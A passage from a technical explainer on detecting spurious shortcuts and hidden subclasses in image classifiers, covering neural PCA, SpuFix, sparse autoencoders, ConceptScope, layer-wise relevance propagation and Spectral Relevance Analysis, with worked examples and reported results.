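Splitting the class into images the network classifies correctly and incorrectly puts 130 of the 200 images with their own subclass, compared with about 100 for a random split. This separation is weak, and the two distributions could overlap heavily, with no gap between them for a clustering method to find.

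The argument also does not apply when the accuracies are equal. A network that has reached 100% accuracy on its training images has no accuracy gap there, so any gap can appear only on new images. Equal accuracy also does not mean that the network uses the same features, as the shape photos and tag photos in the invented horse example illustrate. The merged CIFAR-10 classes show that subclasses can separate even without an accuracy gap.

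Separation does not prove that the network relies on different features, as the snow unit in the same example shows. Even an accuracy gap between subclasses does not prove this. One subclass may contain a shortcut, but it may instead show smaller or blurrier animals, which the network recognises by the same features but with lower scores.

### Which layer and how much training

Subclasses aren't always clearest in the penultimate layer, though it is a sensible default because only one step separates it from the class scores. Nguyen and Kornblith compared layers by how well clusters matched the hidden ImageNet classes. The match was best near the end of the network in a ResNet-50, and in the first of the three fully connected layers in VGG-16, one layer before the penultimate. A vision transformer gave a weaker match than the ResNet at its best layer. Training a ResNet with squared error instead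 of the usual loss weakened the match in its last few layers.

Layers score well in these comparisons when they separate human categories, but that does not show what a decision depends on. It therefore makes sense to group the images in both the penultimate layer and an earlier one. If a group appears only in the earlier layer, later layers have merged it with the rest of the class. The difference may be harmless, like the direction a dog faces, or a shortcut that feeds the same final unit as the real object. The only way to tell which is to change the feature and see whether the decision changes.

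The loss is a poor guide to how much variation remains within a class. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) finds that the two can change on different schedules during training. Copies of the network saved earlier in training may show subclasses more clearly, since visual similarity shaped the merged CIFAR-10 network before the labels did. But this isn't a general rule, because the match between clusters and subclasses fluctuated throughout training in most of Nguyen and Kornblith's networks. An earlier copy can suggest groups to look for, but claims about a finished classifier need to be checked using its final weights.

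Images that the network did not train on can help too, although researchers disagree about how far collapse extends to them. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found collapse only on training images and another that found it on new images as well. To find wrong labels in the training set, one can train a separate network on each half of the images and record its activations for the other half. One should group the two networks' vectors separately because their units do not correspond.

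Retraining a network can also change the groups. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same type of network several times from different random starts. The clusters matched the hidden classes about equally well each time, but in most layers, which images were grouped together varied considerably. A group from one run is therefore evidence about that network but only weak evidence about the dataset.

### The classifier's own layers or an outside encoder

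One can group images by the vectors that a separate network, called an encoder, computes for them, rather than by the classifier's activations. Common choices are CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINO, which was trained on images without labels. Such an encoder may separate images that the classifier treats alike. It can also miss differences that the classifier depends on, because it was trained on other data for another purpose.

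Sohoni and colleagues compared groups found in a classifier's own activations with groups found using BiT, an encoder trained on a very large image collection. In CelebA, men make up only 6% of the blond class, and an ordinary classifier recognised only about 40% of the blond men in the test images as blond. The best-matching group from the classifier's activations contained 88% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only 14% of the group. With BiT, the best-matching group contained 68% of the blond men, and they made up 93% of it.

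The classifier's poor accuracy on blond men implies that its activations differ somewhat for them, but clustering did not isolate them. The comparison with BiT changes both the encoder and how many numbers per image were clustered. The researchers clustered all 2,048 numbers from BiT, but for the classifier they first reduced each image to a single number related to its distance from the decision boundary.

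On the other three datasets, of birds, handwritten digits and skin lesions, the classifier's own activations worked better. The digit classifier had to separate digits below five from the rest, and the researchers had removed most of the eights from its training set. Its activations usually produced a group with many of the remaining eights, but BiT never did.

Training without labels doesn't guarantee finer groups either. Nguyen and Kornblith compared a standard ImageNet classifier with BYOL, an encoder trained on the same images without labels. BYOL grouped broad categories well, but the classifier was better at separating pet breeds and car models.

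The silhouette score would have led to the wrong choice on CelebA. BiT had lower scores than the classifier's activations on every dataset, but its groups on CelebA were much better. Sohoni and colleagues suggest comparing the groups with a small set of images with subclass labels, if one is available.

The choice also depends on what one wants to learn. Groups from an outside encoder reflect differences between the photographs, so they are useful for finding wrong labels and unlabelled subclasses even if the classifier ignores those differences. Comparing the classifier's accuracy, logits and contribution vectors inside and outside a group can show whether it treats that group differently.

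## Finding directions within a class with PCA and sparse autoencoders

A hummingbird photograph can show a feeder, red flowers and twigs, but most clustering methods put it in a single group. Another approach is to look for directions in the network's vector space that each correspond to one feature. Every image has a position along every direction, so sorting a class's images along one direction puts those with the most of that feature first. Researchers have found such directions with a form of PCA and with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that express a vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

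### Splitting the class score into components

PCA on activations can pick up differences that don't affect the class score, such as snow in the horse example. Class-wise neural PCA, which Neuhaus and colleagues developed to search ImageNet for shortcuts, uses contribution vectors instead. A unit with a weight of zero contributes zero for every image, so it drops out. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the contribution vector *c(x)* of every training image *x* in the class.
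2. Average these vectors to get the class mean *m*, and subtract it from each.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together: C = Σ (c(x) − m)(c(x) − m)ᵀ.
4. Find the eigenvectors *v₁*, *v₂* and so on of this matrix, which are the PCA directions.

Each eigenvector is a component, and an image's position along component *l* is

pₗ(x) = vₗ · (c(x) − m)

The entries of a contribution vector add up to the logit minus the bias. The logit therefore splits into one term per component:

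αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × pₗ(x)

logit = average logit of the class + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

Each term α is how much a component moves an image's score above or below the class average. A component's sign is arbitrary in PCA, but flipping it changes the sign of both factors of α, so α stays the same.

### Components that separate images without changing the score

A component can separate two groups clearly and still have a term of zero. The table below applies the formulas to the invented horse photographs, assuming equal numbers of shape photos and tag photos. In the second version, the tag contributes 6.0 instead of 4.0. These numbers come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

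| | Shape photos, first version | Tag photos, first version | Shape photos, second version | Tag photos, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution vector | (4.0, 0.2) | (0.2, 4.0) | (4.0, 0.2) | (0.2, 6.0) |
| Logit | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| First component | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.55, 0.84) | (−0.55, 0.84) |
| Position along it | −2.7 | 2.7 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| Term α | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

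In the first version, the component's entries add up to zero, so α is zero for every photograph. Ranking by α would not reveal the split, although a plot of the positions shows it clearly. In the second version, the terms differ by 2.0, exactly the gap between the two logits.

The first version also shows that a feature can matter even when its term is zero, since erasing the tag would still reduce the tag photos' score from 4.2 to 0.2. The term compares an image with the class average, not with the same image without the feature. Anyone looking for groups should therefore check the positions as well as the terms.

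### A synthetic image for each component

To find out what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the training images with the highest α. They also generated an image by starting from uniform grey and changing the pixels over 200 steps to raise α, with a limit on the total change.

This only works well with an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small pixel changes designed to fool it. With a robust network, the procedure tends to produce recognisable shapes, whereas with an ordinary one it raises α by adding what looks to people like meaningless noise. For one component of the "hummingbird" class, for example, the robust network's picture showed a feeder and no bird.

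The picture also helps show how serious a shortcut is. Neuhaus and colleagues call a shortcut harmful if it is enough to produce the class label without the object. The procedure raises only α, not the class probability. If the picture shows only a feeder and the network still gives the hummingbird class a high probability, the feeder is probably a harmful shortcut.

*DiG-IN* studies ordinary networks by steering a diffusion model, which produces realistic images, towards pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit. In one classifier, "water" was the best single-word prompt for two different units, but the steered images showed subtle differences between them. The method can also alter a photograph to change its value on a neural PCA component.

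### Screening all 1,000 classes

Neuhaus and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50, in which each class has up to 2,048 components. They generated pictures for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose pictures received the highest probability for the class.

A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's picture, its five top training images and heatmaps of the regions that raised α. The researcher marked a component as a shortcut if it met three conditions:

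- The picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
- All five photographs showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps mostly highlighted areas away from the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them all, and 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained.

The screening was designed to find harmful shortcuts, so it can miss other kinds of groups. For example, the network would probably give the tigers labelled "tiger cat" a high probability for "tiger" rather than "tiger cat", so their component might not make the final ten. Looking for wrong labels or subclasses would require inspecting the components before this cut.

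### Testing the shortcuts on real photographs

To test the shortcuts on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. They chose 100 shortcuts, each from a different class, and searched Open Images, which has about nine million photographs. For each shortcut, they took the images that at least two of four classifiers assigned to its class and ranked these images by α. For each one, two people then selected 75 photographs that showed the shortcut but not the class object.

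The photographs show two kinds of error. Sometimes classifiers extend a class to things outside it, labelling graffiti "freight car" or eucalyptus leaves "koala". In other cases, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. For example, water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, and the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

The researchers scored each classifier by comparing its class probabilities for these photographs with those for real test images of the class. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real image gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen shortcut photograph. A classifier that ignores the shortcut should score close to 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the average AUC over the 100 classes, before and after a correction called SpuFix. ImageNet-21k is a larger version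 of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
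| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

More accurate classifiers generally scored higher, but ResNet-101 had a much lower AUC than the ordinary ResNet-50 despite being more accurate. Training on ImageNet-21k helped, perhaps because it has separate classes for some of the shortcuts, such as bird feeders and flags. Further training on the smaller ImageNet removed part of this benefit. For example, one vision transformer's score fell from 0.931 to 0.917.

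Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts come mainly from the training data, since those found in one robust network also affected many others. However, they selected photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong, which probably lowers the scores of those four and of similar networks. The scores are better for comparing classifiers than for estimating how often such errors occur in everyday use.

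A network can also have a high AUC and still make many errors, because the AUC only compares probabilities. One ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it assigned the label "quill" to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting but no quill. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and the network labelled every shortcut photograph "puck". The puck is tiny or hidden in many training images, and the researchers conclude that the network learned to recognise ice hockey players and the rink instead.

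### Evidence from other models

Other studies find shortcuts in stronger models, though their measures are not comparable with these AUC scores. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images within each class by how strongly they show a shortcut, and compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. Even the best of 89 ImageNet models was less accurate on images where the shortcut was weak, and the gap varied greatly between classes. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports that large classifiers, including the vision transformer ViT-L/16, can ignore a clearly visible object and predict an absent class because of another object in the picture.

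*SpurLens* (2025) tests models that take both images and text on the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. For each class, a language model proposed 32 possible shortcuts, and the study reports the one with the largest accuracy gap. For "American alligator", the gap was 4 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, 17 for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for Llama 3.2. Reporting the largest of 32 gaps exaggerates the typical effect, and all these models date from 2024.

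### Correcting the score with SpuFix

SpuFix removes a shortcut's positive contribution from the class score without retraining the network:

corrected logit = logit − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum covers only the components that people marked as shortcuts for that class. It includes negative terms, because a low value on the "feeder" component may mean something other than the absence of a feeder.

In the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop", it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the fix, shopfronts tended to score higher than real bookshops. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, since classes such as "balance beam" include cropped test images in which the object is not visible.

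The researchers had used α both to collect the photographs and to correct the scores, so they also tested SpuFix on 30 photographs of feeders, Venetian buildings and American flags that they had gathered without α. The original network labelled 21 of them "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", and the corrected network gave 7 of them one of these labels.

To correct another classifier, they found the direction in its contribution vectors along which the positions of the class's training images had the highest covariance with α. They then removed the positive part along that direction. The gains were smaller than in the robust network, but accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points in most networks.

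SpuFix only reduces the marked components to the class average, which may include some of the shortcut. In the second version of the horse example, the tag adds 6.0 to a tag photo's score, but SpuFix removes only 1.0 because half the photographs have a tag. If 15% had one, α would be 1.7 and SpuFix would remove 1.7. According to the formula, the correction is strongest for shortcuts that appear in a small part of the class. In the first version of the example, α is zero and SpuFix changes nothing.

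### Components compared with single units

An earlier method by Singla and Feizi inspected single units instead of combinations of units. It ranked units by their average contribution to a class and showed people the top five. It found 630 shortcuts in 357 classes, compared with 322 in 233 for neural PCA, but its criteria were looser and a shortcut did not have to be harmful.

For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components in the network that Singla and Feizi had used. The components generally picked out more varied images than the units did. For "badger", three of the top five units had the same five top photographs. For "groom", four units showed nearly the same thing, though people had marked three of them as shortcuts and one as part of the class. The components for "groom" included ones for brides, ceiling lights, and trees and bushes.

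One reason is that a high average contribution favours units that respond to most of the class, while PCA finds differences within it. The components are also perpendicular, which makes repetition less likely but does not rule it out. For "lumbermill", two pairs of components showed largely the same tree trunks and planks. Perpendicular directions don't necessarily match separate visual features, because two features may often appear together.

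### How sparse autoencoders find features

A sparse autoencoder can learn far more features than the representation has numbers, and the features need not be perpendicular. It has two parts. The encoder turns a representation *z* into a long list of feature activations *f*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *z* from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁z)

rebuilt z = W₂f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the learned weights. Training minimises

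squared rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second part keeps most features at or near zero for any one image, and a larger λ makes the list sparser. Ideally, each active feature stands for a single visual pattern, which people identify by looking at the images that activate it most. Class-wise PCA uses only the images of one class, but an autoencoder can train on the whole dataset, so one can check, for instance, whether graffiti is more common in photographs of freight cars than in those of other classes.

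### Target, context and bias concepts in ConceptScope

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) used this approach to describe image datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on representations from CLIP, the network that matches images with captions. CLIP divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrites using 32,768 features. Choi and Lim discarded features that were never strongly active or were active too often, which left 3,103 features that they call concepts. A language model named each concept from its top five images.

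They sort the concepts of each class into three types:

- **Target concepts** help to identify the class, such as the shell of a sea turtle.
- **Context concepts** appear with the class but are not needed to recognise it.
- **Bias concepts** are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class. A concept qualifies if its average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

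To separate target from context, they hide the part of the image where a concept is active, and then hide everything else. *P* is the similarity that CLIP computes between the image and the class name:

necessity = average of P(whole image) / P(image without the concept)

sufficiency = average of P(concept alone) / P(whole image)

A concept counts as a target if the mean of its necessity and sufficiency scores exceeds a threshold for the class. In one photograph of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 when the region for "freight train" was hidden and rose to 0.27 when only that region was shown. For this image, necessity is therefore 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 and sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, with a mean of about 1.17. Hiding the graffiti barely changed the similarity, and showing only the graffiti lowered it, so graffiti was a context concept.

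The method can show how unbalanced the images in a class are. About 75% of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. A classifier trained on them may do poorly on turtles in the sea, although the proportions alone don't prove this.

Choi and Lim used datasets with known shortcuts to compare ConceptScope with three earlier methods, which train a classifier and look for patterns in its errors. Each method selected the ten images it associated most strongly with a candidate shortcut, and Precision@10 is the share of those images that showed the shortcut. In NICO++, which contains objects in different surroundings, the researchers could vary how closely the surroundings matched the class.

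| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, weakest link | NICO++, middle | NICO++, strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74% |

Waterbirds and CelebA were too easy to reveal differences between the best three methods, so the evidence for an improvement comes from NICO++. ConceptScope detected textures and emotions less reliably than objects, and its patches are too coarse to outline small objects well.

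### CLIP's view and the classifier's view

ConceptScope describes a dataset as CLIP represents it, so it has the same limits as any method that uses an outside encoder. Its necessity and sufficiency scores also measure CLIP's response, so another classifier may not use a bias concept as a shortcut.

Choi and Lim checked whether CLIP's own biases distort the categories. CLIP scored albatross images as more similar to their class name when the background was ocean than when it was forest. ConceptScope still classed both backgrounds as context, because it measures how the similarity changes when parts of the image are removed. The categories also agreed closely across three versions of CLIP trained on different data.

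Choi and Lim divided ImageNet test images by whether their target and bias concepts were strong or weak, then compared the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy was generally highest when both were strong, lower when only the target concepts were strong, lower still when only the bias concepts were strong, and lowest when both were weak. This is consistent with classifiers relying on context, but photographs in unusual surroundings may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

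Two classifiers can use the same CLIP representation differently. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (*From What to How*, 2025) estimated how much each autoencoder feature affects an answer by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. They found that classifying images by comparing their CLIP representations with text was more robust to dataset-specific shortcuts than training a linear classifier on the same representations. In a skin lesion task, the linear classifier relied on background features.

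### Autoencoders inside the classifier

Training a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's own layers avoids relying on features from another network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains one on every layer of a vision transformer and traces how features in one layer affect those in the next. For a photograph of a freight car, the "freight car" feature in a late layer depended on features for graffiti, containers and wheels in earlier layers.

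For each of seven classes with known shortcuts, people picked out the shortcut feature from a single image, and the researchers then silenced it. The mean AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class, reached a mean AUC of 0.917. These averages seem to cover only the seven classes, so they are not comparable with the means over all 100. The results show that a feature found in one image can matter across its class, but not how reliably people would find a shortcut that nobody had reported before.

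The study also compared which features mattered for pairs of images from the same class, and found more overlap in later layers. This is another reason to look at earlier layers as well.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) use a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which learns sparse features that reproduce the computations of their own layer and later layers. To find shortcuts without human labels, they compare how strongly the network links two concepts with how often those concepts appear together.

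To check that the links matter, they set ten important concepts per class to their average values. In an ordinary vision transformer, accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes fell from 70% to 44%, and to 66% when they changed random concepts instead. In CLIP, accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, and changing random concepts did not lower it. This confirms that the classifiers use the selected concepts, but not that the concepts are shortcuts.

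### Finding bias concepts from a classifier's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in a trained classifier without changing its weights. The method needs images with class labels, but no labels for the shortcuts. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. This factorisation describes activations as sums of a small number of concept vectors, with no negative amounts.

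Their method uses the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it misses a waterbird standing in a forest. The bird is there, so what the network lacks may be the usual water background. If it labels a land bird "waterbird", a water background may be responsible. For each class, the method therefore takes these steps:

1. Cut patches from images that the classifier assigns to the class, and find concept vectors in their final-layer activations.
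2. Collect the images of the class that the classifier missed, and the images of other classes that it wrongly assigned to it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image's activations *a*, and take one step that should correct the answer: a′ = a − d × gradient, where *d* is the step size.
4. Check which concepts the step switches on or off.

The bias score averages two net rates: how often the step switches a concept on in missed images, and how often it switches the concept off in wrongly included ones. If "water" newly appears in 70% of the missed waterbirds and disappears from 60% of the wrongly included land birds, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as signs of a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the patches that most activated such concepts were mostly background.

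They then removed these concepts from the activations and measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst:

| Dataset | Original classifier | Bias concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The comparison with random concepts suggests that the method selected features that matter, although the random results on CelebA varied widely between runs. The concepts found in CelebA only weakly matched gender, the known shortcut, and seemed to concern the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that small patches can't capture a feature spread across the whole face.

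The reasoning behind the score also does not always hold. A classifier may miss a waterbird because the bird is small or hidden, and the correcting step could then add features of the bird itself. The method also needs enough misclassified images. In the original horse example, the network classifies every shape photo and tag photo correctly, so there would be nothing to score. One would first need photos that break the link between horses and tags, such as horses without a tag and tags without a horse.

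## Clustering images by what drove the prediction

Grouping images by their activations can separate them by features that the network detects but doesn't use, like the snow in the invented horse photographs. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard on grass. The grass may account for much of the activations even though the network can recognise the dog without it.

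Grouping images by their attributions can avoid this problem. Attributions measure how much each pixel or unit contributed to an image's class score. The simplest are contribution vectors, which split the score only among the units of the penultimate layer. Other methods continue the split back through the earlier layers to the pixels.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for one class and divides it among the units of the layer before. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. A unit's share is its relevance, *R*. If unit *i* contributed z(i,j) to the input of unit *j*, then

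R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i,j) / Σₖ z(k,j)] × R(j)

where *k* runs over all units that feed unit *j*. The contribution z(i,j) is usually the activation of unit *i* multiplied by the weight that connects it to unit *j*. For each unit *j*, the fractions in brackets add up to one, so the unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. This gives the conservation rule:

sum of relevance over the pixels = sum of relevance over any layer = class score

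In the invented horse classifier, a tag photo has a score of 4.2. The first step divides this score into relevances of 0.2 for the shape unit and 4.0 for the tag unit, the same values as in the contribution vector. Suppose the tag unit's activation of 8.0 comes from two earlier units, with 6.0 from a unit that responds to letters and 2.0 from a unit that responds to thin lines. The letter unit then receives three quarters of the tag unit's relevance, or 3.0, and the thin-line unit receives one quarter, or 1.0. The snow unit has a weight of zero for "horse", so it receives no relevance, and neither does any earlier unit that feeds only the snow unit.

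The pixels' relevance values form a heatmap of the image. Positive values mark areas that raised the class score, and negative values mark areas that lowered it. A gradient instead measures how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator, which loses a little relevance at each step. Other variants give more weight to positive contributions. These variants can produce different heatmaps from nearly the same total relevance, so conservation alone doesn't show that a heatmap is right. Researchers disagree about how faithfully attributions describe a network.

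### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may not notice that a few dozen among hundreds share a pattern. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore clustered the heatmaps themselves. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions, and researchers use the name for classifiers that rely on shortcuts. The method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), looks for prediction strategies, which are patterns of attribution that many images of a class share. It has these steps:

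1. Compute a heatmap of the class score for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Write the links as a matrix *W*, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Put each image's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix *D*, and compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W.
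5. Find the eigenvalues of *L*, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump, called an eigengap.
6. Use the eigenvectors as new coordinates for the images and group the images with a method such as k-means.
7. Draw a t-SNE map to display the result.

The Laplacian is useful because it has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the network of links. Suppose six heatmaps form two triangles, with links inside each triangle and none between them. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. Adding one link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but the largest jump still comes after it.

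If the largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue, the heatmaps form a single group, a result the silhouette score can't produce. However, overlap between groups can hide the eigengap. With points drawn from four bell curves, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the curves overlapped slightly, but no gap when they overlapped heavily.

The researchers used a normalised Laplacian to compare classes of different sizes. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave similar results. They built the t-SNE map from the same neighbour links as the groups, so agreement between the map and the groups is not independent confirmation.

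### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small patches in several areas of the image and feeds them to a linear classifier. Both recognised horses about equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

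The network's heatmaps for "horse" formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves when the researchers clustered their pixels. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had clear eigengaps and revealed four strategies:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in portrait-format photographs
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- a source tag in landscape-format photographs

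About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the tagged ones came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Clustering the photographs did not reveal the tag because it covers only a few pixels. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the problem.

To test the tag's effect, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. They then pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier labelled it "horse". The neural network's prediction for the horse photograph hardly changed when they removed the tag.

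Accuracy is not enough to identify a classifier's strategy. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdle, while the network's highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles are usually taken from the front as the horse jumps, so the network may have done better on them because of the view rather than the hurdle.

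One feature, the tag, produced two of the four groups. SpRAy compares where relevance falls in the image, and the tag probably falls in a different part of the grid when the photograph has a different format. Because of this weakness, SpRAy could also split a class by whether the horse stands on the left or the right, or put two different features into one group if they appear in the same place.

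### The aeroplane border

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network only accepts square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in the sky, this usually adds plain blue strips at the top and bottom. In one small group of aeroplane images, the heatmaps highlighted these strips.

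Clustering the raw photographs also separated aeroplanes in a clear sky from aeroplanes on the ground, but this did not show that the network used the border. To test whether it did, Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the photographs in other ways and compared the scores for "aeroplane". Every alternative lowered the average score of the aeroplane photographs, with random noise lowering it most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue less still.

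They then repeated the test on photographs without the "aeroplane" label, where a suitable plain border raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger at the top and bottom than at the sides, which fits the idea that the network had associated aeroplanes with empty sky above and below. Most of the relevance for aeroplanes still fell on the aeroplanes themselves, so the border was a secondary cue. Such cues are easy to overlook without a method that compares many heatmaps.

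### Searching ImageNet

PASCAL VOC has only 20 classes, so a person can compare their eigenvalues by eye. To search ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Anders, Weber and colleagues ranked them automatically in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020). They clustered each class's heatmaps several times, with different numbers of clusters, and measured how far apart the clusters were relative to the spread within them. The average of these measurements is the class's separability score. They also ran UMAP on the eigenvector coordinates, so that the plots matched the clusters more closely.

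Inspecting the high-ranking classes of a VGG-16 network, and later repeating the analysis on relevance in its intermediate layers, they found groups such as these:

| Class | What the images in the group shared |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Stole | The heads of mannequins wearing the stoles |
| Carton | A watermark in Chinese characters across the middle |
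| Laptop | The same computer-drawn laptop lid with different pictures on it |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

The researchers checked the ranking by looking for shortcuts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Higher scores predicted shortcuts well among the top 20 but little better than chance among the other classes, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained shortcuts. The researchers decided for themselves what counted as a shortcut, so the check is somewhat subjective.

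A high score can also come from harmless groups. In "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to the score showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the men's upper bodies came third out of 32. The upper-body group stood out most in an intermediate layer, whereas the laptop lids and grey borders stood out most in the pixels. Anders and colleagues suggest that complex features separate better in deeper layers, though they base this on only a few examples.

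Tests with planted shortcuts show that SpRAy can miss features a network uses. The researchers trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the images of one digit. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8, the separability score was close to zero, yet the network often classified other digits as 8 when they had the same colour.

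Activations did no better in a related experiment. The researchers put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10, trained a network and looked for outliers along the direction in which the airplanes' activations varied most. The outlier score identified the patched images no better than chance (AUC about 0.5). The researchers tested heatmaps on the coloured digits, not on these photographs, so this result does not show that heatmaps would have worked better.

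### From groups to corrections

A group from SpRAy can supply labels that separate images with a suspected shortcut from those without it. Anders and colleagues used such labels to correct the network in two ways. The first adds the feature to images of all classes and continues training, so that the feature no longer predicts one class. The second needs no further training. It finds a direction *v* of length 1 in a layer's activations that separates images with the feature from images without it, and then moves every image to the same position along that direction:

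corrected a = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here *a* is the image's activation vector and *z* is the average for images without the feature. The correction assumes that nothing else the network needs lies along *v*.

To measure how much the features mattered, the researchers pasted a suspected shortcut into validation images from 100 classes. A pattern of puzzle-piece outlines from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made the ordinary network's accuracy fall sharply, while the network with the first correction was still about 50% accurate. But the watermark from "garbage truck" had little effect on either network, even though it had produced one of the clearest groups. The watermark may help the network only when other signs of a truck are present.

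Many correction methods need labels showing which training images contain a shortcut, but datasets rarely include them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels. They chose a difficult but realistic setting with little data and a shortcut that almost always occurs with the same class label, which leaves very few images that break the pattern. They ran each method that needs shortcut labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

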